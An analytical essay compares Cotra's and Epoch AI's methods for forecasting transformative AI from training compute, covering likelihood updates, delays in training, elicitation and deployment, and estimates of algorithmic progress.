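Epoch AI's 2023 model has the same overall structure as Cotra's but gets its requirement distribution by a different method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. This method is based on how well a model would have to predict text for an expert to be unable to tell its work from a person's, rather than on how much computation produced the human brain.

It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing models that relates a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, to the model's size and training data:

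loss = floor + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The central values are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The floor is the error that remains because text is inherently unpredictable. The excess above the floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. If a developer halves the excess, the judge needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

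Epoch AI then had to estimate how long the text should be. It chose scientific research as a task whose automation would be transformative, and noted that an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. An internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length. Human judges also take much longer than ideal ones to spot a machine. The poll's median estimate of this slowdown was a factor of 53, with a wide spread. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective number in the calculation.

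A rough example shows how these inputs produce a FLOP figure. The interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. A human judge who is 53 times slower than an ideal one learns as much from that much text as the ideal judge learns from 400 tokens. If being 90% sure counts as telling model text from human text, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0055 per token, in natural-log units. The least compute that achieves this, over all combinations of N and D, is about 1e34 FLOP. Varying all the inputs at once gives a distribution.

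Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound on the compute required. A model that writes text nobody can distinguish from human text should be able to automate the work, but developers may find a way to get high-quality reasoning with less compute.

### An arrival rate that rises with compute

Epoch AI modelled the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process to account for the fact that runs of about 1e25 FLOP had not produced it. In such a process, events happen at random at an average rate of r per year, and the probability of no event in t years is exp(−r × t).

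Epoch AI made the rate a power of the compute C used in the largest run, with the exponent fixed at 0.3:

r(C) = k × C^0.3

The coefficient k is unknown, and its prior comes from the requirement distribution. For a requirement of T FLOP, Epoch AI sets k so that runs of size T would be expected to produce transformative AI in one year. That means r(T) = 1, so k = T^−0.3 and

r(C) = (C / T)^0.3

Because 10^0.3 is almost exactly two, every tenfold increase in compute doubles the rate. The record consists of several periods, each with a length t_i and a largest run C_i. The probability of no arrival in any of them is the product of the separate probabilities, which gives the likelihood

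L(T) = exp(−Σ t_i × (C_i / T)^0.3)

Epoch AI used eight years at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25. The formula for L(T) is reconstructed from a footnote that describes the procedure in words, so Epoch AI's published code may differ from it in detail.

If the requirement is 1e25 FLOP, the eight years at 1e17 contribute 8 × (1e−8)^0.3, or 0.03. The two years at 1e23 contribute 2 × 0.25, or 0.50, and the year at 1e25 contributes 1. The total is 1.53, and exp(−1.53) is 0.22, so even with a requirement this low, there was a 22% chance that transformative AI would not have arrived by the time of the update. For a requirement of 1e27 FLOP, the total is 0.39 and the likelihood is 0.68.

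Unlike Cotra's procedure, Epoch AI's takes into account how long researchers have had enough compute. If the largest training run stayed at 1e25 FLOP for another five years, Epoch AI's likelihood would keep falling for every requirement, and fastest for the low ones. Cotra's function would not change until someone moved its end points. Epoch AI's approach is sensible because six years without success, despite having enough compute, is stronger evidence against a requirement than a lack of success among researchers who got that compute recently.

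This smoothness means that T is no longer a threshold. With a tenth of the "required" compute, the model gives a 39% chance that transformative AI arrives within a year, and with a thousandth, the chance is still 12%. That is hard to reconcile with T being a minimum requirement. It also conflicts with the rest of Epoch AI's model, where a simulated future counts as having transformative AI only once effective compute exceeds T. T therefore has a different meaning in the update on past years than in the forecast.

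The exponent determines how smooth the update is, and therefore how far above the record the penalty reaches. Epoch AI says it affects only the smoothness, and cites no data for the value of 0.3. With an exponent of one, a requirement of 1e26 would keep 90% of its weight instead of 46%, and 1e27 would keep 99% instead of 68%, while 1e24 would lose almost all of its weight. As the exponent grows, the curve approaches a hard cut at the largest run. With an exponent of zero, compute would make no difference, so the update would leave the distribution unchanged.

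### The separate adjustment for an upper bound

Epoch AI made a second change to its distribution that looks similar but has nothing to do with the absence of transformative AI. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch AI pulled the whole distribution toward 1e25 FLOP by shrinking every distance from that point, on the logarithmic scale, to five sevenths:

new x = 25 + (5/7) × (old x − 25)

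A requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and one of 1e39 becomes 1e35. Almost all of the distribution lies above 1e25, so this lowers most requirements, whereas the Poisson update raises them. The final distribution combines the two effects, so a reader can't tell from it alone how much probability the failure of past runs has removed.

The order of the two steps matters as well. If the rescaling comes first, a final requirement of 1e27 has kept 68% of its weight. If it comes second, that same requirement was about 6e27 when the update took place, and it kept 80%. (The low end caused trouble of a plainer kind too: in August 2023, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations.)

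With both adjustments, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI presented these dates as what a well-informed extrapolation would give, not as its authors' overall views.

### How much weight each procedure leaves

The table shows the share of the original weight that a requirement keeps under each procedure, before the final rescaling. The last column adds one more year to Epoch AI's record, with a largest run of 1e26 FLOP.

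| Requirement (FLOP) | Cotra, 2020 algorithms | Epoch AI, 2023 algorithms | Epoch AI's formula with a further year at 1e26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e23 | 0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 1e24 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1e25 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1e26 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 1e27 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 1e28 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 1e30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In every row from 1e24 up, Epoch AI's update is harsher. But the two updates aren't directly comparable, because a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms becomes a smaller number when restated for 2023 algorithms. Epoch AI also had three more years of evidence, including a training run a hundred times larger than AlphaStar's.

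The comparison is fairer when measured from the largest run each forecaster knew about. At that record, Cotra leaves nothing and Epoch AI leaves 0.22. One order of magnitude above it, they leave 0.25 and 0.46, and two orders above it, 0.50 and 0.68. Epoch AI's update removes less than Cotra's up to about three orders of magnitude above the record and more beyond that, because Cotra's penalty stops at four orders of magnitude while Epoch AI's fades slowly and never reaches zero.

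The two forecasters thus disagree most about runs at the record size. Cotra was certain that the world would have known if AlphaStar's compute had been enough. Epoch AI thought there was more than a one in five chance that the world would still not know a year after the first large enough run. Epoch AI's assumption is more believable near the record, because it takes time to learn to use a new scale of compute. Its long tail is harder to defend, because a year of runs at 1e26 FLOP removes almost 40% of the remaining weight on 1e27, even though nobody in that scenario has yet tried a run of 1e27 and the hypothesis is that 1e26 is not enough.

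### A hard cut on two simple priors

The effect of the prior is easiest to see if we simply truncate the distribution at the largest training run so far. Suppose that runs of 1e26 FLOP have definitely failed to produce transformative AI, that any run with enough compute would have visibly succeeded, and that the prior is a normal distribution over x, the base-ten logarithm of the FLOP required.

A broad normal prior with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4 has 6.7% of its probability below the cut at 26, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Removing that 6.7% and rescaling the remaining 93.3% to 100% moves the median from 32 to 32.3. The failure of every run up to 1e26 FLOP has therefore raised the median by a third of an order of magnitude.

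A narrower prior that sits closer to the cut, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, loses more probability. The cut is one standard deviation below the mean and removes 16% of the distribution, which moves the median to 28.4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers cover the extra 0.4 orders of magnitude in about seven months, so even here the update changes the median date only a little.

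The cut raises the probability that the requirement lies between 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP from 15% to 18% (15% divided by 0.84) under the narrow prior, and from 3.9% to 4.2% under the broad prior. So the same observation makes transformative AI look further away, judging by the median, but also makes it more likely that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough.

Both effects also occur with human lifespans, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who has reached 80 can expect to die at a later age than a newborn can, because deaths before 80 have been ruled out. That person is also far more likely to die at 80 than the newborn is, because the probability of those earlier deaths is now spread over the remaining ages, including 80.

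In the narrow prior, the chance also grows with each step. After 1e25 FLOP failed, the chance that 1e26 would be enough was 10%. Now that 1e26 has failed too, the chance for 1e27 is 18%, and if that also fails, the chance for 1e28 will be 28%. This depends on the shape of the prior. In a mixture of hypotheses with peaks in different places, the chance per step could fall for a while after developers passed the range that the lifetime hypothesis favours, before the short-horizon hypothesis began to dominate.

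The next step's probability is only certain to rise if the cut is hard. A range of requirements gains probability if its likelihood is higher than the average over the whole prior, and loses probability if it is lower. With a hard cut, everything above 1e26 has a likelihood of one, so it has to gain. A gradual penalty also lowers the next step's likelihood, so its probability may not rise. The table applies all three likelihoods to the same two priors, ignoring the difference in base years.

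| Prior on log10 FLOP | Likelihood | Probability removed | Chance that the requirement is between 1e26 and 1e27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 32, deviation 4 | Hard cut at 1e26 | 6.7% | rises from 3.9% to 4.2% |
| Mean 32, deviation 4 | Cotra | 4.6% | falls from 3.9% to 3.6% |
| Mean 32, deviation 4 | Epoch AI | 10% | falls from 3.9% to 2.5% |
| Mean 28, deviation 2 | Hard cut at 1e26 | 16% | rises from 15% to 18% |
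| Mean 28, deviation 2 | Cotra | 10% | stays at about 15% |
| Mean 28, deviation 2 | Epoch AI | 27% | falls from 15% to 12% |

For the narrow prior, Epoch AI's likelihood removes more probability than the hard cut, although it assumes the largest run was ten times smaller. Most of the probability it removes was on requirements that no run had yet reached. It also leaves a 5% chance that the requirement is below 1e26 FLOP, whereas the hard cut leaves none. A forecaster who uses the hard cut has to be sure that if 1e26 FLOP were enough, transformative AI would already be here and everyone would have noticed.

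## Why enough compute might not yet have produced visible transformation

Enough compute produces visible transformation only if someone trains the right kind of model with it, someone draws out the model's abilities, and firms use the model widely enough, for long enough, to change the economy. If any of these steps fails, the world looks just as it would if developers had used too little compute.

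The likelihood of seeing no transformation, given that the compute was enough, is therefore

L = 1 − P(training) × P(elicitation) × P(deployment)

Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do. The probabilities multiply because each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their product is 0.162, so there is a 0.84 chance of no visible transformation despite sufficient compute. The broad normal prior in the previous section had 6.7% of its probability below 1e26 FLOP. A hard cut removes all of it, but with this likelihood it falls only to 5.7%:

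0.067 × 0.838 / (0.067 × 0.838 + 0.933) = 0.057

The narrower prior, which had 16% below the cut, keeps 14%.

Deployment is the least likely step here. Even if training and elicitation were certain to succeed, a 0.3 chance of deployment would leave 4.8% probability on the low end of the broad prior. A forecaster can avoid this problem by updating on whether any model has shown the necessary abilities in direct tests, rather than on whether the economy has changed. Epoch AI ran such a test when it gave six models its own staff's work. This removes the deployment step from the calculation, so the chance of a negative result despite sufficient compute is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the probability on the low end falls to 3.2%.

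### Training the right kind of model

Distributions over the compute needed for transformative AI assume that the necessary data and training environments are available, but laboratories have to find or build them. The requirement could therefore be 1e26 FLOP even if no run of that size has produced transformative AI, because every such run so far may have used the wrong data or environments.

Cotra described two likely ways for the lifetime hypothesis to be true. A model much smaller than the brain, trained with very short horizons, might be enough. Or researchers might design a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, perhaps by building in some of the intuitive physics and psychology that people evolved. Developers have since tested the first idea at great expense by training models to predict the next word, which is about as short a horizon as there is. Their largest training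 runs provide much less evidence about the second.

Training may also be skewed toward tasks that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass tests, because laboratories can most easily use reinforcement learning on them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In early 2026, Redwood Research estimated that models' time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on the test tasks of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Redwood had expected a factor of about four. Easy checking helps because the company can train on such tasks and the model can correct itself while it works. Good judgment improves more slowly and doesn't transfer well from one field to another.

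Developers could get this result with enough compute but the wrong training tasks, or much the same result with too little compute. Redwood Research suspects that judgment comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning. If so, the remedy may simply be a larger training run.

Developers also need time to experiment at a new scale, and Davidson keeps Cotra's allowance of two to five years for this. Grok-3 passed 1e26 FLOP in February 2025, so developers have had only about two years at that scale, the low end of that range. They have had almost four years at the scale of GPT-4, about 2e25 FLOP. A 0.9 chance that someone has trained the right model therefore seems reasonable if the requirement is near 1e25 physical FLOP, but generous if it is near 1e26.

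### Drawing out what a model can do

A developer can release a model without knowing everything it can do. A model's capabilities depend heavily on its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and divides up its work) and also on how many tokens it may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, one to three orders of magnitude more than benchmarks usually do.

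The number of tokens a model can use on a task can greatly affect how well it performs. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the length of cybersecurity task that models complete 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with no further training, the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish one exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a fixed budget understate the best models' abilities most.

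But more tokens do not help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and models were already strongest on these tasks.

Better scaffolds can keep improving a model after its release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds to help weaker ones infer what people in a story believed or wanted. Across 72 runs, the scaffolds produced large and reliable gains, which depended more on the ability of the model that built the scaffold than on the software platform. A model that looks inadequate today might therefore do much better with a scaffold built by a stronger model. However, the weaker model's training compute was not enough by itself, because the stronger model did the difficult reasoning in advance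 and wrote it into the scaffold.

Testing a model without a scaffold can miss abilities it has with a good one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to imitate a model of the same size working inside a scaffold, and the imitators did not match its performance. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. Forecasters who rely on direct tests should therefore ask whether the tester supplied a scaffold, because for some tasks this affects the result.

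When a model shows a new ability after further training, forecasters have to decide whether to count the extra compute. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can do. Human demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either, so the technique alone doesn't show which occurred. If a little extra training brings out an ability the model already had within reach, the original compute was enough and elicitation had failed. If the extra training creates the ability, the original run was incomplete and the extra FLOP should be added to the total.

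Better scaffolds clearly help current models on very large projects, and Redwood Research used its own to work around Claude Opus 4.5's tendency to skip large parts of a task. But it judged that better scaffolds would make only a moderately big difference on METR's tasks, where models fall short mostly because of real limits on their ability. A 0.6 chance of successful elicitation may well be too low for a model that the public has used for a year.

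### From a capable model to a changed economy

Some capable models reach the public late or never. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and attributed this to the model's general strength in coding and agentic work. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists two other models that went only to selected users in early 2026, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. It also describes how US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Claude Fable.

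So far, such delays have hidden only months of progress. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared Anthropic's internal and public models for each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5, and at that rate 5 points is about four months of progress. At the 28.8 points a year measured from Opus 4.5 onward, it is about two months. These conversions are rough, partly because they depend on the index used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview was about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but roughly on trend by outside estimates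 for Epoch AI's own index.

The delay could grow if companies stop releasing their most powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. If they did, public evidence would become a poorer guide each year to what the companies' compute can do. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring a laboratory from using a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Such a rule would help forecasters whatever its effect on safety.

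Outside inspection helps only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can update on METR's conclusions but cannot work out the likelihoods themselves.

Even a public model can't transform the economy if there are too few chips to run it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's models processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 80 million digital workers if an AI needs as many tokens for a day's work as a person thinks in a day, about 240,000. It is enough for 2.4 million to 24 million if an AI needs as many as GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, between 800,000 and 8 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with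 a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that median, and Epoch AI concluded that so few digital workers could not produce explosive growth even if each could fully replace a person.

A large model that learned as efficiently as a baby might take little compute to train, but running it could still take the 1e15 FLOP per second that Cotra attributes to the brain. OpenAI's chips could perform about 1e25 FLOP a day for users, enough to run only about 100,000 such digital workers. The shortage of chips would matter less if a much smaller model were enough.

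The owner of such a model could also rent or buy more compute, since much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Within a laboratory, digital researchers compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that it makes sense to run no digital researchers if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, because experiments are the bottleneck.

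Running costs also depend on the length of the task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer might cost $50 to $100. AISI found that tasks lasting a week take agents billions of tokens. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, so a billion would cost $25,000, more than most skilled people earn in a week. Discounts for text that the model rereads can greatly reduce this cost, but long tasks may still be unprofitable at first even when a model can do them.

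Finally, firms take time to change how they work. They must connect a model to their records, decide who checks its output and who answers for its mistakes, and move people to other jobs. Davidson's definition allows a year for this, but only for firms that make it a priority, and his model leaves out the delay between developing AI and deploying it. If 2% of firms reorganise around a transformative model in its first year and the share doubles annually, it reaches only 32% in the fifth year.

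AI adoption is much faster inside the laboratories than elsewhere. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Gallup's survey found that most US employees did not use AI every day. The difference is partly because agents are better at research code than at most other work, but some of it is probably due to delay in adoption.

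### The case against long neglect

The opposing argument is that a company that already had a sufficient model, or needed only better training data to get one, would have an enormous incentive to find the missing step, and would already have the customers and cash to exploit it. Davidson estimates that AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, less than a hundredth of that. Cotra's efficient markets argument relied on the same incentive when far less money was at stake.

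Many developers are also searching for a sufficient method. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. Cloutier and colleagues judged that two of these open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A sufficient method would stay unused only if all of these developers missed it in every training run.

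Even more people work on elicitation. Once a model is public, many users try to get more out of it, and anyone who automated a whole profession with it would have good reason to say so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relies partly on the lack of such reports. It says that Anthropic's original evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 would probably not have convinced METR that the risk from automated research was very low. METR came to agree partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key domain.

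Secrecy is also hard to maintain. More than two dozen people told Mills about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Mills reports that the unreleased models do not surpass people in virtually every field. A developer can use its own model without waiting for customers to adopt it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that access to Astra before its general release had raised his team's productivity so much that some plans moved forward by six months. Slow adoption elsewhere can explain why growth statistics haven't changed, but a developer with a transformative model would probably show dramatic results quite soon.

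Developers would profit from finding a sufficient method, so they are very unlikely to overlook one for ten years. They could more easily have missed one at a scale they reached two years ago, because the profit motive gives them a reason to search but not the knowledge of which data to collect. The motive also gives more reason to expect that developers have elicited what their models can do than that the effects already appear in growth statistics. This favors direct tests of models over growth statistics as evidence.

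### More years and more laboratories

All three probabilities should rise the longer developers have had a given amount of compute. The values below are again illustrative. The last two columns use the same 6.7% prior on the low end.

| Years at one scale | Training | Elicitation | Deployment | Low end left, judging by the economy | Low end left, judging by direct tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
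| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

When a given amount of compute has been available for only a year, the lack of economic transformation is hardly evidence that more is needed, but after ten years it comes close to ruling that amount out. Epoch AI's time-dependent arrival rate has a similar effect, but modeling each delay as a separate step lets a forecaster see which delay is responsible and change only that number.

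The number of laboratories matters less than it may seem, because they use similar methods. Suppose a sufficient method exists and each of five laboratories has a 0.5 chance of missing it. If they search independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or 0.03. Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that they all miss it because of a shared blind spot, and that otherwise each has an independent 0.29 chance of missing it. Each laboratory still has about a 0.5 chance of missing the method, but the chance that all five miss it rises to 0.30, and a hundred more laboratories would not reduce it below that. If elicitation and deployment were certain, the probability of the low end would fall from 6.7% to 0.2% with independent searches, but only to 2.1% with the shared blind spot.

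The leading developers could plausibly all be overlooking the same methods. They all pretrain large networks on text and then use reinforcement learning, largely on tasks with checkable answers. The small gap between open and closed models shows that there are many capable competitors, but it would also be expected if they all followed the same approach. Repeating that approach every year adds little evidence about untried methods.

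However, a blind spot can explain the lack of visible transformation only during the two to five years of experiments that the requirement allows. If the failure lasts longer, a low requirement could still be correct only if developers lacked the right data or never seriously looked beyond the usual recipe. For 1e26 physical FLOP, five years from the release of Grok-3 will end in February 2030.

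## Converting recent training runs into the algorithms of an older forecast

xAI trained Grok-3 with the methods of 2025, and Cotra's distribution assumes those of 2020, so cutting it at the run's physical FLOP would remove too little probability. A forecaster has to convert the run to 2020 terms first:

run in base-year terms = physical FLOP × g^t

Here g is the annual gain from algorithmic progress and t is the number of years between the base year and the run. For a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025, t is 5. If algorithms improve 1.3x a year, the total gain is 1.3^5, or 3.7, and the run counts as 3.7e26 FLOP. If they improve 3x a year, the total gain is 3^5, or 243, and the run counts as 2.4e28 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten gives 1.3x as the rate Cotra assumed and 3x as Epoch AI's later estimate.

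The forecaster then cuts the distribution at the converted value. With the broad normal prior, which has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4, a hard cut at an unconverted 1e26 removes 6.7% of the probability. A cut at 3.7e26, which is 26.57 on the logarithmic scale and 1.36 standard deviations below the mean, removes 9%. A cut at 2.4e28, which is 28.39 on that scale and 0.90 standard deviations below the mean, removes 18%.

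In Cotra's own mixture, the lifetime hypothesis loses the largest share of its probability. Half of that probability lies below about 1e28 FLOP, so the faster rate removes more than half of it. The short-horizon hypothesis, with a median of 1e31 FLOP, keeps most of its probability at either rate.

Later runs rule out more of the prior. If the largest run of late 2026 used between 5e26 and 5e27 FLOP, it is equivalent to 3.6e29 to 3.6e30 FLOP with the older forecast's algorithms, assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year. A hard cut at that level removes 27% to 36% of the broad prior.

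Faster algorithmic progress therefore brings the forecast date nearer, because effective compute grows faster. It also makes the absence of transformative AI stronger evidence that more compute is needed, because developers have already tried more. Suppose physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year from 1e26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improve 1.3x a year, effective compute reaches the prior's median of 1e32 in 6.7 years, and updating on the absence of transformative AI raises the median enough to add half a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute gets there in 3.1 years and the update adds 0.8 years. Overall, the faster progress brings the median date forward by about 3.3 years.

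The rate of algorithmic progress, g, has to be the same when projecting future supply and when converting past runs. Someone who assumes algorithms improve 3x a year in the projection but compares past runs in physical FLOP counts algorithmic progress as a reason to expect transformative AI soon, but ignores it as evidence against a low compute requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses 2023 as its base year, so a run from 2025 gets only two years of gain, a factor of 9 at 3x a year.

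### Where the estimates of the rate come from

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7x gain in efficiency each year.

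Cotra then assumed slower progress, for reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes in full. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers can optimise directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not directly optimise the compute needed to train one and would have to work through proxies. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its total compute requirement halved. She said that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other and that some readers would want to adjust the rate of progress upward instead.

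Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simple improvements, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a number for the conversion.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models mostly come from comparing existing models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) related performance to model size, data and release date, and estimated about 3x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x for that study. One weakness is the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate up to nine times too fast. The *International AI Safety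 Report 2026* quotes 2x to 6x a year from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, in which Meta used one recipe at several sizes, and averages 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x, each year. This figure depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x.

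Two other estimates are close to 3x. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured performance by time horizon and got about 3.5x a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The improvement shared by all developers was 7.5x between a period centred on spring 2023 and one centred on late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. Within single companies, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so using one multiplier for every run of a given year is crude.

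Some published rates don't belong in this conversion. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Part of that gain can come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output and the larger one's training compute goes uncounted. As Epoch AI points out, this helps a developer catch up, but doesn't let a developer who has trained models with up to 1e25 FLOP reach new capabilities with another 1e25. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 3x a year, but for the efficiency of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mocks the habit of treating agreement between rates for different quantities as confirmation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools estimates of both kinds,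 focusing mostly on running costs, and gets about 2.5x a year, but notes that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

Controlled experiments give lower figures. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with up to 1e19 FLOP, using a published recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57x a year, rather than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

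The table applies these rates to a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025. The last column is the time from 2025 until effective compute reaches the broad prior's median after the cut, if physical compute grows fivefold a year.

| Rate | Basis | Run in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Probability removed | Years to the revised median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | Cotra's assumption | 3.7e26 | 9% | 7.2 |
| 1.57x | Dwarkesh Podcast, small controlled runs | 9.5e26 | 10% | 6.2 |
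| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.3e27 | 11% | 5.9 |
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, language models | 2.4e28 | 18% | 3.9 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 7.8e29 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 1e31 | 40% | 1.8 |

The 80% interval around that best guess runs from 2x to 50x a year, and the corresponding cuts remove 13% and 73%. Uncertainty about the rate thus matters more than the choice between a hard cut and a gradual one. These rates are all for past years, and more recent runs may need a higher one because pretraining loss fell faster during 2026.

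### Gains that grow with scale

A single annual rate assumes that an improvement saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing one modern component at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the components they tested saved less than a factor of ten, and most individually saved less than a factor of two.

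The exception was the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM and is now the architecture of nearly all language models. Its advantage grew with compute, from a saving of about 6x at 1e15 FLOP to 28x at 1e17, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the totals are very rough.

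Forethought also gives their projection for 2017 to 2025, in which algorithms improve 21,400x if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155x if it stays at 1e18 FLOP. The larger kind of figure is the relevant one for converting a frontier run, because a run of 1e26 FLOP gets the gains available at its own scale. Scale dependence is a good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress if compute stops growing, but not to shrink the conversion for runs developers have already done.

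The choice of starting point is a more serious problem. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM and not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Cotra's base year is 2020, when researchers already had the Transformer. A rate measured from 2012 counts the Transformer's arrival as progress, so it may not hold from 2020 onward.

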